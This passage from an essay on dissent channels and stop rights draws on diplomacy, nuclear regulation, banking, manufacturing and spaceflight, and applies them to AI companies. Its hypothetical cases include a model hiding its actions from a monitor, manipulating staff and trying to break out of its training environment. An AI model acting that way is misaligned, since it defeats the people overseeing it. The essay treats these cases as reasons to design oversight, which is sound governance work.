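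AFSA often gives fewer than four awards. The Washington Times reported that by 2013 AFSA had found no senior winner in five of the previous seven years, and that the awards for specialists and entry-level officers had also lacked winners four times since 2007. The mid-level award had gone without a winner in only two years since 1968. Susan Johnson, then AFSA's president, suggested that politics had made senior diplomats more careful. Political appointees held 7 of the department's 18 leadership posts in 1975 and about two thirds of 36 by 2012, and they were likely to promote people they knew. Johnson also complained that members had begun to nominate colleagues for what was once ordinary professional behaviour. Naland (2024) attributes the gaps to a shortage of nominations.

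Diplomats kept dissenting in those years, sending slightly more cables than before. The gap is mainly among senior officers, who have the most influence to lose, as Thomson argued in describing the effectiveness trap. They can also get a lot done by telephone, so some may never need the kind of dissent that wins a prize.

AFSA says dissent will "absolutely not" hurt a diplomat's career. It lists award winners who became ambassadors and assistant secretaries, and The Foreign Service Journal (2013) adds that most winners of the entry-level and mid-level awards reached the senior ranks. These careers are weak evidence that recognition helps objectors gain decision-making authority, because colleagues nominate people they already admire, who might have risen anyway. Dissenters whose careers collapsed early may also have had nobody left to nominate them. Comparing winners with nominees who narrowly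 missed the prize would be a much better test.

Hiram Bingham's case does not fit AFSA's answer well. As a diplomat in Marseilles in 1940 and 1941, he disobeyed orders and issued visas to more than 2,000 Jews and opponents of the Nazis. The State Department eventually forced him out, and AFSA honoured him in 2002, after his death. Unlike the other winners, Bingham could act on his objection himself. He could issue visas even against orders, which gave him real authority over who escaped. A diplomat who could only write to Washington about the refugees would have saved far fewer of them.

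### The awards in 2025 and 2026

AFSA held its 2024 ceremony in the State Department's auditorium (The Foreign Service Journal, 2024) and its 2025 ceremony at Georgetown University (Institute for the Study of Diplomacy, *Celebration of Exceptional Diplomatic Service and Constructive Dissent*, 2025). By the 2025 ceremony, the Trump administration had dismantled USAID, and the mid-level award went to ten officers who had opposed the dismantling in a Dissent Channel cable that March.

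AFSA (2025) credits the cable with prompting questions from Congress, but the agency still closed. One of the ten, Andrea Capellán, said that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the cable existed. Another, Eric Burkett, was proud to have objected "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". The senior award that year went to Carrie Muntean, who, shortly before retiring, had circulated a plan for holding the department's leaders to account. Muntean saw the award as a sign that the work had value "even if the powers that be did not see it".

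*AFSA Honors RIFed AID Staff for Constructive Dissent* (Murphy, 2025) quotes another of the ten, Sam Kraegel, calling the award "the honor of a lifetime". Chester, who speaks alongside Kraegel, complains that staff had expected a dialogue about the cuts and never got one. The award meant a great deal to people who knew they had lost, but it didn't stop the criticism. This is weak evidence against the idea that recognition quiets objectors, because the award came from their union after their agency had gone, when management had nothing to gain from their silence.

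AFSA's *Awards and Honors* lists a single dissent award for 2026, and the winner is Burkett again, this time for a success. In 2020 he sent a paper through the Dissent Channel proposing that the department merge two job categories for its technology staff, and the department did so in 2022. Burkett used the same channel both times, but the 2020 paper offered leaders a complete plan for a problem that government auditors had raised repeatedly, and no president had a political stake in keeping the two categories separate. The auditors may deserve some of the credit AFSA gives Burkett. The award came four years after the reform, so it can't have helped bring it about.

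AFSA also gave a special achievement award in 2026 to Charlee Doom, a mid-level USAID officer who challenged the loss of medical support for staff and their families during the shutdown. Doom organised more than 150 affected people, pressed senior leaders and took cases to Congress. By AFSA's account, this led to several rounds of extensions to health cover for people including some who were in late pregnancy or being treated for serious illness. It also led to an inquiry that could have ended in her dismissal. Doom had no formal authority over these decisions, and her influence seems to have come from the number of people involved and from outside pressure, as Selznick would have expected.

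Both institutions have survived so far. In May 2026 the State Department's manual still referred to an internal dissent channel, and AFSA is taking nominations for its 2027 awards. But in AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey that drew 1,061 responses in August and September, some diplomats said that their reports had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. Participation was voluntary and AFSA is in open conflict with the administration, so the survey can't show how common this is. If those diplomats are right, a dissent channel can stay open while employees stop reporting ordinary bad news.

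### Panels for technical disagreements

Engineers can often point to a measurement when they dissent, unlike diplomats, who mostly disagree about judgements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, handles such technical disputes through its Differing Professional Opinion process, created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement to leaders from those that try to resolve it, and treats the NRC's as the most instructive example of the second kind.

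An employee might believe, for instance, that the agency has not dealt with a safety fault at a plant. A panel of three people reviews the case, ideally experts on the subject from outside the employee's chain of command. If the employee wants to stay anonymous, a surrogate can argue the case. An employee who thinks the panel did not address the concern can appeal.

This kind of review would suit Ines better than a letter to the Secretary. Three engineers could rerun her tests and tell the company whether the model hides things from its monitor, and her director would not be on the panel. They would give more weight to her logs than to her reputation. But a review takes time, and requesting one doesn't by itself halt anything. Unless the company suspended the launch during the review, the panel might not agree with her until a month after the release.

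To judge a process like this, one would want to know how often the agency changed a technical decision after an employee filed a dissenting opinion, and whether outside experts who reviewed a sample of past cases thought the employee was right.

Besides the NRC, agencies with dissent channels include the Department of Energy, the Food and Drug Administration's drug evaluation centre, and NASA, which created its process after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. In 2020 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed the channels at the State Department and five other federal agencies. It found that staff used most of them infrequently. Under presidents of both parties, people often saw the channels as ineffectual, and many who could use one still feared retaliation.

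Those are the two reasons for silence found in the workplace studies, futility and fear, and both persist here despite official promises. The review covered scientific agencies as well as the State Department, so the politics of diplomacy can't be the only cause. The fear may also have a legal basis. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the federal Office of Special Counsel considers whistleblower protection for people who use a dissent channel "untested". The watchdog group wants Congress to amend the law so that it clearly protects them.

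### A dissent channel for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the American government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. The proposal includes a dissent channel modelled on the NRC's. Unlike the State Department's channel, it would be open to contractors. The project's internal auditors could sit on its panels. Whistleblower law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out made a catastrophe less likely. Current law requires contractors to prove a substantial and specific danger, a harder standard that an engineer like Ines might be unable to meet.

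The proposal relies on a separate rule, rather than the channel, to stop training runs. Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt through one designated person whose job is to carry out the order. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing. If the threat looked credible, the matter would go within several more hours to the project's board, which would decide whether to resume.

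The board would also need a supermajority to approve each main step, including the start of training and the first use of a model inside the project. Before each vote, the technical team would have to show that going ahead was safe. If it couldn't, the project would not move to the next step. This resembles the remedy in Aghion and Tirole's footnote, in which a superior approves nothing until the subordinate has ruled out the damaging option.

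An immediate danger, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment, needs a halt because a panel is too slow. Settling whether a rare fault matters takes longer than an hour's halt allows, so that question suits a panel. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use the power to halt for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause and reviewers must answer quickly. Staff would then be back to having only a right to an answer, although it would be due far sooner than the State Department's 30 working days.

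Nobody has tried this design, which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Its main advantage over the State Department's channel is that Congress would give the board its authority by statute, so the head of the project could not take it away by rewriting a staff manual.

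## Jobs that carry the power to stop: banks, factories, oil rigs and spaceflight

Banks employ risk officers to restrain traders and loan officers, who usually earn more by taking risks. Listed American banks must publish who their executives are and what the best-paid ones earn, so researchers can compare banks where risk officers rank high with banks where they don't.

### Risk officers and bank losses

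Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 bank holding companies that owned 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank every year on six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average. They compared the score with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year.

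When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the following year was about 13% lower, a drop from the average of 4.7% to roughly 4.1%. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that difference faded once the researchers controlled more carefully for bank size.

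A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, even if the officer made no difference. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in caution between banks, but a bank can also grow more cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, which the bank's own caution could hardly have caused. The result held, but it isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size also share markets and regulators. The researchers think both explanations are partly true.

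Their score also measures the officer's rank and pay, but not whether the officer could refuse a trade. The researchers raise the possibility that banks, to please their supervisors, appoint risk managers who have no real power. When they separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with better oversight. Neither was significantly associated with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time.

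*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) addresses authority more directly by examining whom the risk officer reports to. Among 85 large banks, shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008 were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither reporting line. Including the officer among the top executives made no clear difference.

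Those are very large effects, but they come from comparing seven banks whose officer reported to the board with six whose officer reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the gap. The governance data are from 2006, before the losses, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines. However, the researchers found no way to rule out a third factor behind both.

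The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides a better test because it forced some banks to appoint risk officers. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had to add these with banks that already had them, and with banks just too small for the rule. Their summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, which CLS Blue Sky Blog published in 2023, reports that of 120 versions of the analysis, 3% showed a significant fall in risk, 14% showed a significant rise, and the rest showed no clear effect.

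Perhaps risk officers never mattered much, and the banks that had them in the earlier studies were just more cautious. Or perhaps banks that are forced to appoint a risk officer give that officer little power, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. The law required banks to fill the post, which doesn't in itself give the officer a veto.

### A veto over mortgages

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examines about 76,000 mortgage applications made between 2008 and 2011 at a large European bank where risk managers held a veto. Loan officers, whose pay depended on how much they lent, could approve safer applications on their own. For riskier ones, a risk manager on a fixed salary made the final decision, usually within a day or two and without speaking to the borrower.

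In May 2009 the bank extended this veto to a band of loans that loan officers had previously approved themselves. The odds of default in that band fell by about 60% relative to loans whose rules had not changed. Berg also compared loans just on either side of the new credit rating cutoff. Needing a risk manager's approval cut the odds of default by about two thirds, and no such drop appeared at the same rating before May 2009. It is much harder to attribute this result to the bank's general caution, because one bank made all the loans and a fixed rule determined which ones a risk manager saw.

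In slides for a talk, Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate who once argued against candidates for sainthood, someone who knows no more than the others but has different incentives. Appointed devil's advocates did poorly in Nemeth's experiments, but they could only argue, whereas a loan officer at this bank had to satisfy the risk manager or lose the loan. An appointed critic may therefore need a decision right more than a sincere critic does.

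However, the study has no group of loans that risk managers could advise on but not refuse, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the veto rather than from a second person reading the file. A bank also learns within a couple of years which mortgage borrowers stopped paying, whereas a board that lets Ines hold a launch may never find out whether she was right.

### The andon cord

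Toyota gives a kind of stop right to everyone on its assembly lines. A worker who notices a fault, or can't finish a job in time, pulls a rope called the andon cord. The line usually keeps moving after a pull, though Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a pull stops the whole factory.

The pull sounds an alarm and lights a lamp, and a team leader comes to help. Meanwhile the car continues to the next fixed position, the point where each worker completes a full cycle of work. According to Lean Blog (2026), this gives the leader and the worker perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to fix the fault, and the line stops automatically only if they haven't fixed it by then. A company booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay: it allows the supervisor time to solve the problem, and it keeps the different jobs in step if the line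 halts.

The leader can prevent the stop only by dealing with the problem before the car reaches the fixed position. If the leader ignores the lamp or is still arguing at that point, the line stops. Ines's director, by contrast, could ignore her memo and the model would still ship on Thursday.

Toyota treats pulling the cord as part of the job. It has little reason to punish workers who pull it, because a fault costs less to repair at the station where it arises than after workers have built the rest of the car over it. Workers also pull the cord so often that nobody stands out for doing so. Lean Blog (2007) cites a BBC report that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week. At a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled it twice a week.

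Ford had copied the system with some care, working with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened and training team leaders to answer the calls. The BBC attributed the difference to "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. The comparison covers only two plants in one news report, and a pull may not have meant the same thing at both. But Toyota's workers are unlikely to have encountered a thousand times as many faults, so most of the gap probably comes from what workers expected to happen if they pulled.

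### Stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon

Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, also had the authority to stop work. Transocean owned the rig and was drilling a well for BP. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Coast Guard and the offshore energy regulator investigated together, and the regulator's report listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause.

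The most important warning came that evening, when the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again. It rose repeatedly in the drill pipe. They then tested a second pipe, saw nothing flow, and accepted a colleague's theory that the first reading was harmless. Experts who advised the presidential commission on the spill rejected the theory. The commission found that neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test.

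The crew's right to stop the job was of little use once they had persuaded themselves that the well had passed the test. If a written rule had required them to treat any pressure in the drill pipe as a failure and stop work, nobody would have needed the courage to object or even the insight to see the danger.

Fear may also have contributed. In a survey on the rig a month before the blowout, 46% of participating crew members felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The well was also about six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget. On the day of the blowout, BP and Transocean managers visited the rig and praised the crew for seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day's work. That praise was for avoiding injuries such as falls and crushed fingers, and a crew that is very good at avoiding them can still misread a well.

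The federal stop-work rule for offshore operators came after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. It still depends on somebody recognising an imminent danger, which is the step that failed on that rig.

### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and after a cold launch in January 1985 he found that hot gas had got past one of them. That July he warned his managers in a memo that a failure could kill people.

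On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone not to launch the shuttle Challenger below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. The launch was due after a freezing night in Florida. NASA's booster managers objected, and one asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his vote, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

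Boisjoly had no right to stop the launch, but his company, Thiokol, came close to having one because NASA wanted its written recommendation before launching. Thiokol recommended against the launch, then reversed its position the same evening. The presidential commission led by William Rogers concluded that the company had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest launch polls, in which one "no-go" from any station holds the rocket, as a model for AI companies. That protection was missing in Boisjoly's case because the officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the engineers' objection.

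The engineers also presented their case badly. They showed that seals had been damaged on cold flights, but seals had also been damaged on one warm flight, and NASA's managers cited it against them. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage to the comparison and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Half an hour's work on data the engineers already had would have made their argument much stronger, but they had spent the day preparing for a meeting that evening.

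After Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and testified, Thiokol kept him away from NASA and from the important work on redesigning the joint. Some colleagues shunned him because they thought he was endangering their jobs. He went on leave within months and never returned to the company. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. The award helped make him a well-known lecturer on engineering ethics, but it gave him no further say over boosters.

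Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. The company demoted McDonald after he testified, but after members of Congress threatened its contracts, it put him in charge of redesigning the joint. The objector who gained authority therefore had the support of the company's largest customer, as Selznick would have predicted. However, McDonald was also more senior than Boisjoly and may have been the more obvious choice.

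### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked three times for the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but the mission managers did not pursue the pictures. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email reminding colleagues of NASA's posters that said "If it's not safe, say so", but never sent it to the managers. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

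The engineers needed the power to order a photograph more than they needed a veto, because a right to stop a launch is useless once the shuttle is in orbit. The accident board thought that if NASA had known about the damage early, it might have managed a difficult rescue. The board also observed that managers had made the engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA usually demanded proof that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove the shuttle was unsafe without the photographs.

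The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff attended shuttle meetings but were passive. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work, and its managers had a schedule to keep. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority to take charge of the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

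NASA first gave this authority to engineers who held warrants from its chief engineer, and later divided it among separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their funding comes from outside the programmes they oversee. They can hold up a decision at their own level, but a disagreement with a programme manager can go up to NASA's administrator, who can overrule them.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted "no-go" on the next shuttle flight because foam might again break away from the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Because the crew had this refuge, Scolese and O'Connor didn't fight the decision further. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely.

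The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, since a launch with a one in fifty chance of disaster would also usually end well. But his overruling differed greatly from Thiokol's in 1986. Griffin had final authority, and he heard the objection from the people who held it, gave his reasons, and took public responsibility for the risk. Both objectors kept their jobs, and Scolese later served as acting administrator.

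### The case against stop rights

Investigators study the flights and wells that ended in disaster, so we hear mostly about objectors who were right. The mortgage study gives some idea of how common false alarms are. Risk managers turned down about a fifth of the applications they reviewed. If the average default rate for such loans was 5% over two years, and the managers halved it among the loans they approved, then about 15% of the rejected borrowers would have defaulted, while the other 85% would have kept up their payments, at least at first.

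The rejections were still worthwhile. A default rate of 15% over two years is about 7.5% a year, and the bank expected to recover around 69% of a risky loan that failed. It would have lost about 2.3% of the money lent each year, more than twice its usual margin of 1%. A right to stop can be worthwhile even if most decisions to stop are mistaken, as long as the harm it prevents is large enough compared with the losses from stopping. Whether that holds for AI launches depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, and people at AI companies disagree about both.

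Delay can also harm people outside the company, for instance when a useful medical model arrives months late. It makes the people who cause it unpopular in good times. Aebi and colleagues point out that a strict risk officer could have held a bank's returns below its competitors' before 2007, which would have been hard to explain to shareholders. An AI company might similarly lose patience with a careful engineer long before anyone knows whether her caution was justified.

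A second decision-maker can also make the first one less careful. At the mortgage bank, people blamed excessive defaults on risk management rather than on the loan officers who had proposed the loans. Experiments by Falk and Kosfeld (2006) suggest that some people also work less hard when they feel controlled. Berg found fewer defaults despite both problems, but if a company gives Ines a veto, the product team might leave the safety testing to her.

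Shared authority is particularly dangerous in an emergency. As the Deepwater Horizon burned, an engineer went to trigger the system that would disconnect the rig from the well, and the captain told him to wait. The engineer triggered it anyway, but it didn't work. The Coast Guard found that the rig's divided chain of command, with one person in charge during drilling and another when the rig was under way, had caused confusion about who could give the order.

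People also learn to get round a stop. Some loan officers in Berg's study changed the figures they had entered until an application no longer needed a risk manager. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), a separate study of nearly a quarter of a million loans, found that loan officers paid by volume widely manipulated credit ratings, and that those who were behind did it more towards the end of the year. An earlier version of the paper describes loan officers running an application through the system repeatedly until it cleared the cut-off. Similarly, employees at an AI company might rerun a safety test until the model passes, or describe a launch as a limited preview because previews need no approval.

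NASA did something similar openly. In 1985 its booster managers placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of the damaged seals, so no shuttle could fly until somebody resolved the problem or waived the constraint. The manager responsible waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. The constraint stopped launches by default, but one person who was answerable for the schedule could waive it with a single signature.

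### When people use a stop right

Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why workers in Georgetown pulled the cord so often and nobody on the Deepwater Horizon stopped the job. Suppose Ines puts the probability that a danger is real at **q**, and the probability that her stop will hold at **r**. Preventing the harm is worth **V** to her, and a false alarm costs her **F** in reputation, pay or friendships. She gains by stopping when

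q · r · V > (1 − q) · F

If V is 100, the probability of danger at which she would act varies a great deal. The figures are illustrative.

| Cost to her of a false alarm (F) | Chance that the stop holds (r) | She stops if she thinks danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 100% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 50 | 10% | 83% |

Ines could have the same written right in every row, but in the first she acts on a vague suspicion and in the last she waits until she is nearly certain, by which time the model may have shipped. Fear and futility, the two reasons for silence in the workplace studies, make each other worse here. The formula also understates what objectors risk, because it counts only the penalty for false alarms, and Boisjoly suffered heavily for being right.

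A company can lower F by making stops small and frequent. An engineer who pauses a test run for an hour, on a day when twenty others have done the same, risks very little, while the only person to delay a launch that year risks a great deal, regardless of the company's policy on reprisals. Quick help also matters because it keeps mistaken stops short. A Toyota worker gets a team leader within seconds, and a loan officer gets a decision within a day or two.

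Raising r depends mostly on who can lift the stop and what that person stands to gain. Lund's company wanted to please its customer, and NASA's booster manager could waive his own constraint. A stop is more likely to hold if only someone outside the project, whose pay and budget don't depend on the schedule, can lift it, and if that person must hear the objector directly and give reasons. In 2006 Griffin did hear objections directly and give reasons, but he was under pressure to finish building the space station, so even that arrangement was only partly independent.

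Neither change helps if Ines puts q too low, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew did. She would need the means to investigate, including the power to order a test, which Columbia's engineers lacked. She would also need a threshold that the company set before anyone saw the results. If the company had agreed in the spring not to release any model caught hiding its actions until someone could explain why it did so, Ines would only have to report what she found.

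## What AI companies offer employees who object, short of a decision

Anthropic encourages its employees to argue with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, where their colleagues can read it. Amol Avasare, who leads the company's growth team, described the practice in an April 2026 podcast from Lenny's Newsletter, *Head of Growth (Anthropic): “Claude is growing itself at this point”*. Each employee has a "notebook", a Slack channel where they post what they are thinking about and which anyone in the company can join. After one company-wide meeting, an employee complained in Amodei's notebook about how he had put something, and a big debate followed. Avasare says that challenging leaders publicly like this builds trust.

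This is a mild form of recognition, because the company treats objecting as something a good employee does. It also reaches more people than the "favorite dove" compliment that Thomson's boss gave him. But the employee was complaining about how Amodei had said something, which is a much smaller objection than trying to stop a launch. Avasare doesn't mention in the Lenny's Newsletter conversation that anything changed afterwards, and he is an executive describing his own employer to a large audience.

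Leaders use the notebooks too. Avasare says the notebooks help leaders spread their views as the company hires, so that it runs "a tighter ship". He mentions a post of his own about being comfortable with leaving money on the table. That message favours caution, but a leader could also use a notebook to persuade staff that a launch is safe.

Dario Amodei says he spends a third or more of his time on Anthropic's culture. According to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he talks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks, takes questions, and tries to be "unfiltered". *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that he trusted employees to keep what he said confidential. His candour probably depends on that confidentiality, but it also means outsiders rarely learn how an argument ended. Digital Today, a Korean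 news site, reports the view that how a company reviews objections matters more than openness.

If Ines worked somewhere like this, she could post her logs in the chief executive's notebook this afternoon, much faster than the State Department's thirty working days, and hundreds of colleagues might see them. The company would then lose more trust by overruling her than by ignoring a private memo, which in Baker and colleagues' terms makes her borrowed influence a little more secure. But if the chief executive read the logs and disagreed, the model would still ship on Thursday.

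### An interview about losing money

Anthropic also tries to hire people who would accept a loss for the sake of safety. Axios' *Scoop*, published while the company was still private, reports that every candidate has a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue, and a former employee said interviewers get suggested questions instead of a script.

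The question about the stock is about how a candidate would react if someone else decided to stop, not whether the candidate would ever push for that decision. Candidates also have to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it, which comes closer to showing whether they would push.

If the interview works, it should make objecting easier. Ines's colleagues would all have said they could live with worthless stock, so they might forgive her for a two-week delay. But candidates give nothing up by saying so in an interview. Axios notes that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and anyone who has read about the question knows which answer to give. One person wrote on an anonymous forum that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it.

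Hiring for belief in the mission could also make employees less suspicious of their leaders. Amodei told a podcast host that everyone at Anthropic has faith that everyone else is there for the right reason. An engineer with that much faith may assume that someone with better information has thought through a launch that worries her.

### Honours from outside

Avasare describes no award, bonus or title for the Anthropic employee who complained about Amodei's remarks, and OpenAI's 13-page policy on raising concerns doesn't create one. Both companies document general approval of objecting, but nothing comparable to the trophy and $4,000 that American diplomats can win for dissent. Managers may thank objectors privately, or promote them for reasons that never become public.

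Outsiders have honoured AI objectors by name. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that his refusal risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Time* magazine put him on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI that year.

By then Kokotajlo had left OpenAI, and a magazine has no control over what the company releases. An outside honour may still encourage people who remain, and it does not put the recipient under an obligation to the chief executive, which was the risk with the company awards that Frey and Gallus studied. It could also make managers warier of the next outspoken engineer, if they come to expect that she will end up in the news.

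### What a report to OpenAI sets in motion

Companies have put more in writing about reporting channels than about recognition. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. Staff can go to the Compliance team at any time or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that Compliance also runs. The policy counts cutting someone's responsibilities because they raised a concern as retaliation. Ines's director would therefore break the rules by moving her to another project for objecting, though the company could describe the move as ordinary performance management, which the policy allows.

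OpenAI separates misconduct from what it calls AI safety concerns, and promises different things for each.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | Usually investigators from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| First reply | Aims for two business days | No deadline stated |
| Later replies | An update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | Notice when the review has ended |
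| What the review settles | Whether somebody broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Pause in the meantime | None stated | None stated |

The last two rows matter most to Ines. Compliance would ask whether the people deciding on her model's release were the right ones and knew about her tests. If so, it could conclude that the company was already making the decision properly and take no further action. Compliance would also decide whether to send the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The word "pause" appears once, where the company asks employees who disagree with a decision to "pause and reflect" on whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate.

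It makes sense to treat the two kinds of report differently, because an investigator can usually find out whether a manager falsified a record, while people can look at the same logs and honestly disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. But this doesn't explain the lack of deadlines for a reply. The State Department promises diplomats a reply within a set time, and foreign policy is at least as much a matter of judgement.

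How Ines is treated could also depend on where the policy draws the line between the categories. It lists noncompliance with the company's safety framework as a safety concern but intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. She would be owed an update within 30 days if she could show that her managers had knowingly skipped a required test, but not if they had followed every rule and were wrong. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) credits OpenAI with introducing these deadlines but doesn't mention that they appear only under misconduct.

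AIWI otherwise gives the policy a fairly good review. The 2024 version was three pages long, and Transformer criticised it for routing reports through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. The new version gives the central role to Compliance, and AIWI judges that it wholly or partly meets 8 of the 13 recommendations it had sent OpenAI. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no way for an employee to take a case directly to the board's committee, and no evidence that the promise not to retaliate is legally binding beyond what statutes already require.

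Anonymity would do little for Ines, because a report that described her tests would identify her to anyone on the project. Unlike an argument on Slack, an anonymous report is also hidden from colleagues, so they can't object when the company sets it aside.

### Reporting a broken rule at Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it applies to suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and that unpublished policies cover other kinds of wrongdoing. Employees can report anonymously through an outside firm's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was company co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. AIWI's account mentions no pause in training or release while a report is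 under review.

Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of changes to its framework. The March 2026 entry records an update to the reporting policy that added channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help employees who are unsure, because asking a question is easier than making an accusation. For concerns that don't involve a broken rule, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

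Under a policy like this, Ines's best option depends on what the company's framework requires. If it bars the release of models that evade their monitors, she can report a violation. If the framework doesn't address this, she can raise the issue as a suggestion in the forum. A company can also change its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to halt training under certain conditions, so conduct that an employee could have reported as a violation may comply with the rules a month later.

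AIWI wrote in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to release their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind had told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Google's code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Neither Meta nor Google's parent company answered Transformer's questions on the subject. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company, which AIWI doesn't name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

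Outside graders give companies some reason to write these policies. The company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) included 16 questions about whistleblowing and 3 about the use of models inside the company. Publishing a good policy is a fairly easy way to answer the 16 questions well, and as Meyer and Rowan would point out, the policy needn't change how anyone decides on a launch.

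### The law in California, Europe and Washington

Company policies are promises that the company can withdraw. Statutes are harder to withdraw, though they differ a great deal in whom they cover.

| | Who is covered | What they can report | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law's transparency rules | Damages, legal fees and court orders against retaliation |
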